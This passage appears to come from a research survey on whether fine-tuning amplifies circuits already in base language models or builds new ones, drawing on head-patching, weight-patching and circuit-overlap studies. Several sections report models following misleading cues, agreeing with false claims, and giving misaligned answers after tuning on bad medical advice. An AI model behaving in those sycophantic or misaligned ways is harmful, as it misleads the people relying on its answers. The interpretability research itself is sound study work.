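The results with invented labels count against a simpler explanation, that instruction tuning made the model more confident in general. Greater confidence would explain why R and P rose by roughly the same factor. But when the outputs of all the heads at the end of the prompt were replaced, the tuned model lost 0.60 and 1.00 nats on two kinds of invented label, about the same as the base model's 0.69 and 0.95. The heads' contribution therefore did not grow for labels without a meaning, so tuning did not strengthen the circuit for every kind of label either.

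The gain helped little when the examples conflicted with the meanings. With swapped labels, the odds in favour of the correct answer rose from about 1.4:1 to about 1.7:1. The competing signal grew almost as much as the useful one, even though the tuned model also suppressed it more. When Gao and Gao removed the heads outside their set in layers 16–27, P rose by 4.9 nats in the tuned model, compared with about 2 in the base model.

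### Cue-following that chat format leaves dormant

Gupta and colleagues used four main types of cue, meaning text that points to a wrong option without real evidence. The cues were misleading remarks, fake earlier answers attributed to the model, irrelevant facts about the wrong option, and examples that pair the same question with a wrong answer. Researchers usually treat these as separate biases.

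For each model, they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those from the prompt without the cue, and counted how many answers switched back. In instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching eight heads together reversed 69–92% of the switches across the four types of cue. Patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Llama and Gemma, heads chosen using only three types of cue still reversed 60–98% of the switches caused by the fourth. The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the top eight reversed 44%.

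To test how much this tendency depends on the format, Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 383 combinations of question and cue in several forms:

| Model and format | Correct without the cue | Switched to the cued option, if correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 77% of 183 |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 0% of 11 |
| Base, chat format, after eight ordinary exchanges | 25% | 46% of 97 |
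| Base, chat format, after the same eight exchanges without speaker roles | 14% | 0% of 53 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (Tulu-3), chat format | 56% | 63% of 216 |

The first four rows all use the same weights. In plain text, the base model follows cues at least as readily as the fine-tuned model does in chat format. The base model loses this tendency in chat format, but eight exchanges between a user and an assistant partly restore it without any training, as would be expected of a dormant mechanism. In a related test, Gupta and colleagues patched six of the circuit's heads in the base model after such exchanges. This undid 53% of the switches, while patching random heads undid at most 7%.

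The short fine-tuning runs on about 200 ordinary examples support the same conclusion. The eight heads that Gupta and colleagues identified in Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama reversed 54–73% of the switches in their briefly tuned models. The two kinds of model were fine-tuned separately and had only the base model in common, so the shared circuit most likely comes from pretraining.

These experiments provide less evidence on whether the dormant part is specific to cues. The base model can barely answer multiple-choice questions in chat format, so training may bring back a general ability to choose an option, with cue-following as a side effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they found may overlap with heads that select answer letters in general. In a test with free-form answers, patching the circuit reversed only 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama,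 and the Llama figure was barely better than chance.

The later RL stage was closer to amplification. The models could already answer in chat format before RL, so a missing trigger can't explain a change. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option before and after RL in the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 training sequences. The effect rose in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where RL had hardly changed the weights. Eleven of the increases were statistically significant, and most were below eight percentage points.

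### When another mechanism hides the effect

A masked mechanism can be hard to recognise because the overall score looks the same as if it were missing. The smallest model that Gao and Gao tested was the Qwen3-0.6B base model. When the labels were swapped, the examples pulled it towards the correct label by 1.07 nats, and the meanings of the words pulled it away by 1.10. These effects nearly cancelled, so its average preference for the correct answer was −0.03 nats. Someone who saw only this average would wrongly conclude that the model cannot learn labels from examples.

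In the 8B model, the pull from the examples was 3.90 nats and the opposing pull was 2.85, a difference of 1.05 nats. Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a working gate at every size. The larger model follows swapped labels because the balance between these parts is different, not because it has a kind of part the small model lacks. This comparison is between model sizes, but training could unmask a mechanism in the same way.

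Training produced this kind of shift in a study of conflicts between a text and a model's memory. If a user writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is, the model can answer from the text or from what it memorised. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and tested how often each one followed the text. They trained five with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL that scores several sampled answers to a question against one another. They trained three with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO.

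Before training, the model followed the text in 55.8% of the cases in which it gave one of the two answers. Supervised training mainly on conflicts raised this to 62.0%, and DPO raised it to 64.6%. On a second test, drawn from the same source as DPO's training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. Of the five GRPO versions, the two trained four times each gained 0.6 and 1.7 points on average, neither clearly different from zero. Only one version directly rewarded following the text, and it gained only 0.8 points in a single run.

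To find out what training had changed, Gupta and Gupta first examined the starting model. They averaged its residual stream over questions where it followed the text, then subtracted the average over questions where it followed its memory. The result was a direction, a list of numbers they could add to the residual stream to push the model towards the text.

Adding the direction to the untrained starting model raised the share of answers that followed the text from 46.7% to 56.9%. DPO reached 75.9% on the same questions, so the direction recovered

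(56.9 − 46.7) ÷ (75.9 − 46.7) = 35%

of DPO's gain without any training. The model's ability to answer from memory when there was no text hardly changed. It had kept its knowledge but relied on it less when the text disagreed, as the masking account predicts.

The heads also stayed largely the same. Gupta and Gupta ranked all 336 heads by the effect of removing each one, in the starting model and in each trained model they examined. At least seven of the top eight were the same every time, while the top eight for a task that required only recall were entirely different. During DPO, most of the gain on the second test appeared in the first fifth of training, and the direction hardly rotated.

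But this overlap does not show whether the text's influence grew or memory's influence shrank, because the same eight heads could be the most important in either case. The direction is also only part of the explanation, since it reproduces just 35% of DPO's gain at that strength.

Gupta and Gupta also subtracted the direction from the trained models, which greatly reduced the share of answers that followed the text. In the model with supervised conflict training, the share fell to 26.7%, below the starting model's 46.7%. The questions were not exactly the same, but the subtraction clearly removed more than training had added. This shows that the trained model still depends on the direction, but not that the gain from training came through it.

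As they point out, "pre-existing" in their title means only that the mechanism was present in their starting model, which had already been instruction-tuned. The mechanism may come from pretraining or from that earlier tuning, so the study is not direct evidence about what a base model contains.

### Did the heads change, or did their inputs?

As with the Value Fetchers in entity tracking, a head may look stronger only because earlier layers send it a stronger signal.

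Weight patching, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, tests a head's own contribution to the change:

share restored = (score of the base model with the head's new weights − score of the base model) ÷ (score of the tuned model − score of the base model)

For attention heads, they copy only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share the same key and value weights.

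Gupta and colleagues did the reverse with cue-following, putting the base model's query and output weights back into six important heads of the fine-tuned Tulu-3 model. The model still chose the cued option 81–82% of the time, compared with 80% before, whereas the rate should have fallen if training had built the tendency into those weights. In Gemma-2-2b the rate fell only from 100% to 95–99%. Restoring the key and value weights in Tulu-3 made no real difference either.

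Weights in the early layers did matter. When Gupta and colleagues copied the MLPs of the first two layers from the fine-tuned Tulu-3 model into the base model, the base model's rate in chat format rose from 21% to 57%. Copying the first twelve layers in full raised it to 90%. The same two changes raised the share of questions that the base model answered correctly without a cue from 3% to 22% and 72%, respectively. The early layers therefore seem to have helped the model handle chat format in general, which let the later heads work much as they already did in plain text.

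To study the increase during RL, Gupta and colleagues took the checkpoint from before RL and the later one, and ran each with the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the first reader heads (the heads that attend to the letter of the cued option). When the cue was an answer suggested by the user, this moved each checkpoint's response 61–73% of the way to the other's, in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

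Changing attention to the cue at the reader heads had much less effect. It moved OLMo-2-7B a little over a third of the way to the other checkpoint and did not move Tulu-3-8B towards it. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from how earlier layers prepare the reader heads' input. Swapping only the queries in the six layers moved the response 46–57% of the way, which suggests that RL partly changed what these layers attend to.

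The controls weaken this conclusion somewhat. Gupta and colleagues had required in advance that the six layers have more than twice the effect of the strongest control, and in Tulu-3-8B they did not. Two random sets of layers that included layer 17 moved the response 63–74% of the way, and swapping layer 17 alone moved it 64–68%. This layer contains the model's main writer head, which helps turn the cue into an answer, so in Tulu-3-8B the change also acts through a layer in the circuit.

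A second round of controls excluded all layers with known circuit heads. None of the 20 new random sets per model moved the response as much as 30%, but Gupta and colleagues designed this round after seeing the first. With two further types of cue, the original swap moved the response 48–78% in the three cases with a measurable difference to explain, while one control reached 47%. The main tests used fewer than 60 questions per model. Across all their experiments, the researchers list thirteen rules that they set in advance and did not meet.

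Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, provide separate evidence that changed inputs can produce a new behaviour. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which its attention heads read when generating each new token. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on twelve tasks with LoRA, then had each original model generate answers using its fine-tuned version's cache.

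When the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache, it often took on the new behaviour if that behaviour was a matter of style or disposition, such as answering in German or agreeing with false claims. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The original model never gave such answers on its own, but it did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. Skills such as extracting data into a set format mostly did not transfer.

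The fine-tuned model's own key and value weights helped produce its cache, so the cache is not purely an input. Fine-tuned models also relied less on their cache when Loos and Eberle used higher learning rates or trained all the weights. Still, their results are a reason not to generalise from cue-following to every task. Training may change a disposition mainly through what the heads read, and a skill mainly through how the model processes the current token.

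It is still unclear whether the readers in the in-context learning circuit became stronger or received clearer information about which class each label belongs to. Gao and Gao kept the 189 heads and replaced the others only at the end of the prompt, so the labels earlier in the prompt still held whatever the tuned model had stored there. Putting the base model's weights back into the readers, as Gupta and colleagues did for cue-following, would help distinguish the two explanations.

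## When does fine-tuning bring in parts or connections the base circuit did not use?

Llama-7B could answer two thirds of the box questions before fine-tuning on arithmetic. Wang and colleagues object that studying cases like this biases the results towards amplification. If the base model already does a task well, researchers will find a mechanism for it there, and fine-tuning can do little except improve it. GPT-2, for example, scores about 98% on a standard test of identifying who received an object. But developers often fine-tune a model because it does a task badly.

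### Arithmetic that the base model does badly

Wang and colleagues therefore trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on arithmetic problems that it mostly got wrong:

| Task | Before training | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting numbers up to 300 | 18.3% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
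| Values of a linear function | 32.0% | 100% |

They traced a circuit in the base model and at ten checkpoints during training, each time keeping the strongest 5% of connections. To compare how fast components and connections changed, they calculated

change rate = average number of changes between successive checkpoints ÷ number in the first circuit

Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Training mostly added components in the middle and later layers, and added and removed connections mainly in the middle layers. The early layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast with LoRA, two other lightweight training methods, and training of all weights, and in two larger models. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by rewiring components that were already in use.

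A further experiment suggests that these changes matter for performance. Wang and colleagues gave LoRA extra capacity in the five layers whose connections had changed most. The model then scored 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 78.4% for ordinary LoRA, which had slightly more trainable parameters, and 77.5% when the extra capacity went to five random layers. The rewired layers were evidently good places to add capacity, but the experiment does not show that the new connections themselves produce the correct answers.

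The hardest task combined two steps, as in (43 − 7) × 21. The base model solved 0.9% of these problems, and the best trained version solved 67.2%. Even here, 69 of the 100 strongest connections in the two-step circuit also appeared among the 100 strongest in the combined circuits for the single steps. Arithmetic circuits overlap a good deal anyway, since the addition circuit and the multiplication circuit shared 51 of their top 100. Still, the model seems to have assembled much of its two-step method from parts that also serve simpler arithmetic. (Whether RL can teach new combinations of existing skills is a separate dispute.)

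### Why new connections are weak evidence of a new mechanism

Wang and colleagues found faithful circuits in the base model, and these were more stable than an untrained model's when the researchers altered the questions. But the base model gets most sums up to 300 wrong, so finding a circuit that faithfully reproduces its behavior doesn't show that it had a working procedure that fine-tuning could strengthen.

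The low scores don't rule out that the model already had some procedure. A sum of this kind has hundreds of possible answers, so 18.3% is far better than guessing. Most of the tasks therefore test what fine-tuning does when the mechanism is poor, not when it is absent.

The comparison between components and connections is also uneven because a model has far more connections. A model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the size of Pythia-1.4B, has 408 heads and MLPs but about 80,000 possible connections between them. A circuit with 5% of those connections has about 4,000, or roughly 20 per component if each connection counts for both components it joins. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so the circuit could replace most of its connections without losing any components. Connections near the cutoff can also enter or leave the circuit after tiny changes in strength.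 A ratio of two or three is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) provides such a baseline for a different task, in which a text conflicts with what the model has memorised. The study measured overlap as the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two random sets of 10 heads rarely overlap by more than about 0.05, and two random sets of 50 connections hardly overlap at all, so the same score is stronger evidence of continuity for connections than for heads. The top 50 connections in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama had an overlap of 0.61, meaning the two versions shared 38 of the 50. General instruction tuning left most of the strongest connections in place, at least for a task of this kind.

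High overlap between heads can also be misleading. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared a dense model with a version in which most weights are zero. At first the two seemed to share many heads but few connections, the pattern Wang and colleagues report. But many heads had identical scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule had picked the same ones in both models. When ties were broken at random, the overlap between heads fell sharply. A second method, which produced no ties at the cutoff, gave a head overlap of 0.006, about what would be expected by chance.

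Running one model's circuit inside the other would be more informative. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) does this for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it, and measures how faithful each model's circuit is in the other. The base and instruction-tuned models shared many of their top 5% of connections. A similar test for Pythia could keep only the base circuit's connections in the fine-tuned model. If the model still solved most sums, fine-tuning would have improved the old connections. If accuracy fell back to around 18%, the new connections would be essential.

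### Heads that enter the circuit during reasoning training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) make the stronger claim that training a model to reason at length before it answers brings in new components as well as new connections. They compared a baseline that was already instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct) with versions they trained by SFT or GRPO, and with a distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek had trained the distilled model on solutions written by its much larger R1 model.

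For questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the baseline's circuit contained 56 heads. Distillation added 32 new heads to the circuit, SFT added 34, and GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training data. Distillation kept about two thirds of the baseline's heads, so nearly half of the heads in the distilled model's circuit were new.

SFT and GRPO also differed in when new heads appeared. During SFT, about half of them appeared within the first 100 steps, and most then stayed. During GRPO, heads appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that distillation and SFT add new pathways, while GRPO mainly improves the use of existing ones.

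To test whether the new heads matter, they set the outputs of between five and ten heads to zero in the distilled model. They did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on AIME, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and on the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC):

| Distilled 1.5B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
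|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Without new heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Without heads found only in the baseline's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem, and the fall in 2025 is three. On GPQA and AMC, removing heads that had supposedly dropped out of the distilled model's circuit lowered scores more than removing the new ones. Circuit membership is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter for performance. In the 7B version, removing new heads raised three of the four scores, including AIME 2024, which rose from 40.0 to 53.3.

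Setting a head's output to zero is a crude test because it gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Park and colleagues also tried a milder test, which replaces the outputs with averages. In a pilot on AMC, this lowered the score from about 60 to about 50 whether they applied it to five new heads or five baseline heads, so it did not distinguish the two groups.

If training had merely strengthened these heads, turning them up in the untrained baseline might reproduce some of the benefit. Park and colleagues multiplied their outputs by 1.3. For the heads that entered during GRPO on grade-school word problems, they also tried halving the outputs:

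| Baseline model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| SFT heads × 1.3 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| GRPO heads × 1.3 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |
| GRPO heads × 0.5 | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |

GRPO training on these word problems brought the model's scores to about 20 on AIME, 43 on AMC and 67 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Scaling up the heads' outputs produced part of the MATH gain but lowered the other two scores. Scaling them down helped more on both MATH and AMC. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the heads' outputs were too weak and training amplified them. The results also don't prove that training built a new mechanism, because scaling a head's output doesn't change which positions the head attends to or what it copies.

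Another result suggests that some of the new heads already mattered before training. When Park and colleagues removed about ten of the SFT heads, the scores on all three tests fell to almost zero. They compare these scores with the intact baseline's, so they seem to have run the test on the baseline model. If so, that model already depended on heads that its circuit had left out. Those heads may have fallen below the cutoff.

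The prompts could also explain the new heads. To trace the baseline's circuit, Park and colleagues gave it a question followed by the start of a typical baseline answer, such as "To solve this problem, we'll". The contrasting prompt started the answer in the style of a reasoning model, for example "Okay, so I have this problem". For the trained models, they swapped the two. The comparison therefore changes the text as well as the weights, so a head that helps a model continue reasoning-style text could be mistaken for one that training created.

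Their own work on Qwen3-8B shows that changing the prompt alone can add many heads to the circuit. Users can switch this model's reasoning on or off through the chat template, and many more heads appeared in the circuit with reasoning off, although the weights were the same. Separating the effects of the prompt and training in the main comparison would require tracing the baseline's circuit on the trained models' prompts.

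A head that is new to a circuit may do the same job as heads already in it. In Xu's study of OLMo-1B, for example, more heads joined the induction circuit after it first formed, and none dropped out.

A component can also learn something new without any change in the list of parts, so an unchanged list doesn't show that fine-tuning added nothing. All of the MLPs in the baseline's circuit were still there after distillation, but an MLP is large enough to take on new content while keeping its old role. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* reports a case of this kind. The cybersecurity model inherited the general Llama model's early detector and the late layer that combines the evidence, but its MLPs also learned to link the full names of suspicious PowerShell terms to the decision to block a command.

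### How much circuits change when there is little to learn

A circuit might change during training even if the model has nothing to gain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, a different team from the one that studied sycophancy, tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through ten rounds of supervised fine-tuning. They measured the distance between two circuits by adding up the changes in every connection's effect:

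circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect after − effect before|

This avoids a cutoff, so a connection that gets slightly stronger adds only slightly to the distance.

In Mistral-7B, the attention parts of the circuit moved an average of 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ on three tasks where the model's initial accuracy was below 40%, compared with 0.98 × 10⁻⁵ on three where it was above 70%. This supports Wang and colleagues' objection that a study's choice of task affects its conclusion.

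Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on the three easier tasks, using only questions that the model already answered correctly. The average distance was still 0.97, about 60% of the distance on the hard tasks, even though accuracy fell by three to seven points. The tasks differ in other ways, so one cannot simply subtract one figure from the other. But the result shows that a changed circuit is not enough evidence that the model learned a new method.

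Measurement noise probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Chen and colleagues also traced each circuit on two random samples of the questions and compared the two rankings of its connections. For the attention parts, the rankings had a correlation of 0.68–0.85 on the tasks the model did well and 0.45–0.53 on the tasks it did badly. A circuit whose rankings vary more between samples will also seem to change more during training.

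In this study, attention moved more than MLPs on most tasks, especially on skills such as continuing a repeated pattern. Circuits for factual recall moved less. The evidence for continuity in the entity-tracking and cue-following studies comes mainly from attention heads, the part of the model that moved most in this one.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues tested whether training needs parts outside the base circuit. They trained only the 800 weight matrices ranked most important in the base circuit and froze the rest. This worked no better than training 800 chosen at random. They then found the circuit in a model that had already been trained without restrictions, and trained those parts of the original model instead. This gave clearly better results on arithmetic. The useful parts to train were therefore not simply those that mattered beforehand. But this doesn't establish that training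 builds a new mechanism, because a model can improve an old one by changing weights in the layers that feed it.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared SFT with RL on science questions, starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Of the 297 heads in the starting circuit, about 68% were also in the circuit after RL and about 52% in the circuit after SFT. SFT learned the new task faster but damaged other abilities more.

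These percentages are less impressive when compared with chance. The starting circuit covers more than half of the model's 576 heads. A random set the size of the SFT circuit, about 265 heads, would include 46% of the starting circuit, only six points below the SFT figure. For RL, chance would give 51%, which is 17 points below the actual figure. The gap between the methods is real in this experiment, but with circuits this large, neither percentage is strong evidence about whether a particular mechanism survived.

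Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe the RL run as starting from the SFT model. If so, RL brought back some heads that SFT had dropped, which suggests SFT had weakened them without dismantling them. The share of original heads also rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second rounds of one RL run. The heads that mattered most at the start did not gain more than the others under either method. They would have if amplification simply made the strongest parts grow most. Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied a single model and say other models and tasks are needed to confirm the pattern.

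### When the model can read ahead

The clearest case of new connections comes from a drastic conversion that Kong and colleagues studied. Other developers had turned next-token predictors into masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks over several steps and can use the text on both sides of a blank.

Two of the four tasks depend mostly on earlier text: naming the person who received an object, and completing a year with a later one. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In one, the model fills a gap in the middle of a passage. In the other, called Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 24 from 4, 6 and 8 with 6 × (8 − 4). For Qwen2.5-7B and its converted version, Dream, the results were:

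| Task | Shared connections out of the top 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | about 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| A later year | about 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Filling a gap | about 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Countdown | about 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |

The last two columns give the average depth of the circuit, weighted by each layer's contribution. On both tasks that need the whole sequence, the computation moved from the middle of the network to the first few layers, and the same shift occurred between Llama-2-7B and its converted version. Overlap was a less reliable indicator, because the gap-filling circuits in Qwen and Dream shared more connections than the circuits for naming the recipient, and overlap was low on every task in the Llama pair.

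Kong and colleagues analysed only questions that both versions answered correctly, so failures by the original model can't explain the change on Countdown. The original model already had some way of solving these questions, but the converted model used almost entirely different top connections. Conversion also raised Qwen's accuracy on the full Countdown test from 23.6% to 47.7%.

Ablations support both parts of this account. On the recipient task, removing the connections that the two versions shared cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%, so the model still relied mainly on the inherited connections. On Countdown, removing selected components in layers 2–8 of the converted model reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while removing random or later components left it at 89.4%.

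This is good evidence that training can reorganise a mechanism when the old one suits the new setting badly. It's less clear how far the result applies to ordinary fine-tuning, because conversion gives the model access to text it previously couldn't use, so some of its useful connections had no counterpart before. The exact overlap also depends on the contrasting prompt. With a different one, overlap on the recipient task rose from 0.19 to 0.39, though the depth of the circuits changed little. Kong and colleagues report the early-layer ablation only for the converted model. Running it in the original model would show whether Countdown already depended on those layers before conversion.

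## Where do circuit studies put the cutoff for "already present"?

Few components of a language model have exactly zero effect on a task. Researchers therefore have to decide how large an effect counts before they can say that a base model already had a circuit, or that training added heads to it. Studies of fine-tuning set this cutoff in different ways, and the same measured effect can count as "already present" under one cutoff and "new" under another.

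### What each cutoff is relative to

In the entity-tracking study, a head stayed in the circuit if it contributed at least 1% to the circuit's accuracy. Prakash and colleagues measured this by removing a group of other heads from the circuit, then removing the head in question as well:

contribution = (accuracy without the group − accuracy without the group and the head) ÷ accuracy without the group and the head

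The result depends on which heads are in the group, because a backup head matters more once the head it backs up is removed. The margin is also small, since 1% of the circuit's full accuracy (66% on 500 questions) is about three questions.

For their arithmetic circuits, Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections to be sure that faithfulness exceeded 70%. Earlier work on simpler tasks had exceeded 85% with only 1–2% of connections. To compare the first circuit with the last, they then kept only the connections above the 95th percentile of scores. Park and colleagues kept a fixed number of top-scoring connections, and counted a head as emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's. In the sycophancy study, Chen and colleagues compared the ten strongest heads in each range of layers.

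All of these cutoffs except the 1% rule depend on rank. If training doubled every effect in a model, the ranking would stay the same, so the rank-based cutoffs would select the same circuit even though training had amplified all of it. A connection can also drop out of the top 5% without getting weaker, because others have become stronger than it.

A cutoff can instead depend on performance. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the pretraining of the Pythia models. At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest circuit that used up to 5% of the model's connections and kept at least 80% of its performance, so the bar rises as the model improves. They caution that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does a task badly, generally mean little. They also found that a circuit's size can fluctuate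 considerably while the model keeps using the same algorithm. The growth from 72 to 175 heads in entity tracking would therefore be weak evidence of a new mechanism even if the searches had started with the same number of heads.

Xu counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity for the induction pattern was at least 50 times a reference level. The cutoff was 100 times for heads that attend to the previous token and 30 times for heads that attend to the first token. Fixed cutoffs like these can reveal a general strengthening, but researchers still have to choose the values.

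| Study | What the cutoff keeps | What it is relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Heads that contribute at least 1% | The other heads in the circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | The top 5% of connections, then those above the 95th percentile | The model's other connections |
| Park and colleagues | A fixed number of connections | The model's other connections |
| Chen and colleagues | The ten strongest heads in a range of layers | The other heads in those layers |
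| Tigges and colleagues | The smallest circuit with 80% of the performance | The model's own performance |
| Xu | Heads above a selectivity of 30, 50 or 100 | A fixed value for each type of head |

A gap in the measurements makes a natural boundary, because any reasonable cutoff then gives the same answer. Chen and colleagues found such a gap when they looked for the layer after which a model retrieves its answer. They defined it as the last layer where the median effect was below 0.1, but any cutoff from 0.050 to 0.131 would have picked out the same layer in all three models. The effect stayed near zero in the early layers and then rose above 0.66 within two layers. Prakash and colleagues had no such gap when they chose how many heads to keep.

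### A worked example

Suppose a study counts a head as part of the circuit if its effect is at least 0.10, and measures three invented heads before and after fine-tuning. The table also shows the labels that slightly different cutoffs would have given:

| Head | Effect before | Effect after | Cutoff 0.08 | Cutoff 0.10 | Cutoff 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.11 | Reused | New | Not in the circuit |
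| B | 0.11 | 0.40 | Reused | Reused | New |
| C | 0.001 | 0.11 | New | New | Not in the circuit |

With the cutoff at 0.10, A counts as new although it hardly changed, and so does C, which had almost no effect before training. B counts as reused, although its effect more than tripled. Moving the cutoff by 0.02 in either direction changes at least one label.

A simple alternative is to calculate how much of the final effect was there before training:

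share already there = effect before ÷ effect after

This gives 82% for A, 28% for B and 1% for C. Even without a cutoff, A looks like reuse, B like amplification and C like construction. Sorting heads into these three categories would still require a cutoff, but readers can see from the shares how close each head is to it.

Park and colleagues use a related measure in an appendix:

relative change = (importance after − importance before) ÷ (importance after + importance before)

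The measure would give 0.10 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.98 for C if applied to raw effects, and a negative value for any component that gets weaker. But Park and colleagues first divide each component's importance by the model's total, so a component can appear to grow only because others shrank. They applied the measure to whole blocks of attention and MLP layers in Llama-3.1-8B and a distilled version, where the first layer's attention gained importance. Their main results rely on the yes-or-no definition of an emergent head.

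### How much was there before training?

None of the studies reports the share already there, but it is easy to calculate from their published figures. For the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads in the sycophancy study, it is:

0.051 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 44%

For the answer-retrieval heads, the same calculation gives 0.117 ÷ 0.118, or 99%. The opinion heads therefore fit amplification and the answer-retrieval heads fit reuse.

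The 44% share is probably too low because Chen and colleagues picked these heads from the tuned model. Their slope of 1.33 across all the early heads corresponds to a share of about 75%, which is probably too high because of measurement noise. Measuring the share on questions that weren't used to choose the heads would narrow the range.

For entity tracking, accuracy can stand in for the effect. Guessing would get 14% of the questions right, so the calculation should use only the accuracy above that:

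(66 − 14) ÷ (82 − 14) ≈ 76%

About 76% of the fine-tuned models' above-chance accuracy was present before the arithmetic training. This is a share of the behaviour, while the 44% is a share of the effect of particular heads, so the two are not directly comparable. It also doesn't follow that the original heads produce 76% of the fine-tuned performance.

The share of a circuit that counts as already present can depend a good deal on the measure. In the Qwen3-4B in-context learning circuit, the signal that follows the examples rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats, so 39% of its final value was already present. The model's overall preference for the right answer with swapped labels rose from 0.35 to 0.55 nats, which gives a share of 64%.

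Test format can matter even more. The Llama-3.1-8B base model followed misleading cues 77% of the time in plain text and never in chat format, while the supervised fine-tuned model followed them 63% of the time in chat format. The base model's share of the fine-tuned rate is therefore 122% when tested in plain text and zero in chat format, so a low share can mean that a mechanism was dormant rather than weak.

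The measure also doesn't account for what a head does. If a head copied names before training and copies positions afterwards, with equal effects, its share is 100% even though its function has changed. The share is also meaningless when an effect changes sign. For example, a head that went from −0.05 to 0.11 would have a share of −45%. For heads like C, where the first effect is close to zero, small measurement errors can change the share severalfold.

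### The same model can yield many circuits

Comparing a circuit before and after training only makes sense if the method would find roughly the same circuit twice in an unchanged model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for edge attribution patching and its variants, the fast methods that most of these comparisons use.

In GPT-2 small, the effect of a single connection varies between inputs. When the effect was measured exactly, by patching each connection on each input, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average. With the fast approximation, it often exceeded the average. If head A in the worked example had a standard deviation about equal to its average effect, the 95% confidence interval for that average over 100 questions would be about 0.07–0.11 before training and 0.09–0.13 after. Both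 intervals include the cutoff of 0.10, so the label "new" could easily be due to the choice of questions.

Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 random samples from each set of questions, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit in each. The table shows the average overlap between two such circuits from the same model, where 1 means that they contain identical connections:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
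|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| A later year | not given | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Verb that agrees with its subject | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

These figures provide a baseline for comparing models. *Rewired or Gated?* found an overlap of 0.61 between the strongest connections of a base and an instruction-tuned Llama. Méloux and colleagues used different models, a different task and a different method, but 0.61 is within the range they found between two samples of questions for a single Llama model. Training may therefore account for little or none of the difference between the base and tuned models' strongest connections.

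Some of this instability comes from poor circuits. On the recipient-naming task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of inputs. When Méloux and colleagues used new datasets of the same kind instead of resampling one, the disagreement fell to 15% for the base model and 22% for the instruction-tuned one, and the overlap rose to 0.86 and 0.76, respectively.

But faithfulness alone can't determine which circuit is the right one, because different search settings can produce different circuits that are about equally faithful. On the later-year task, the researchers searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of settings. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of inputs, but they had between 10 and 28 connections, and some overlapped by less than 0.10 with the researchers' reference circuit.

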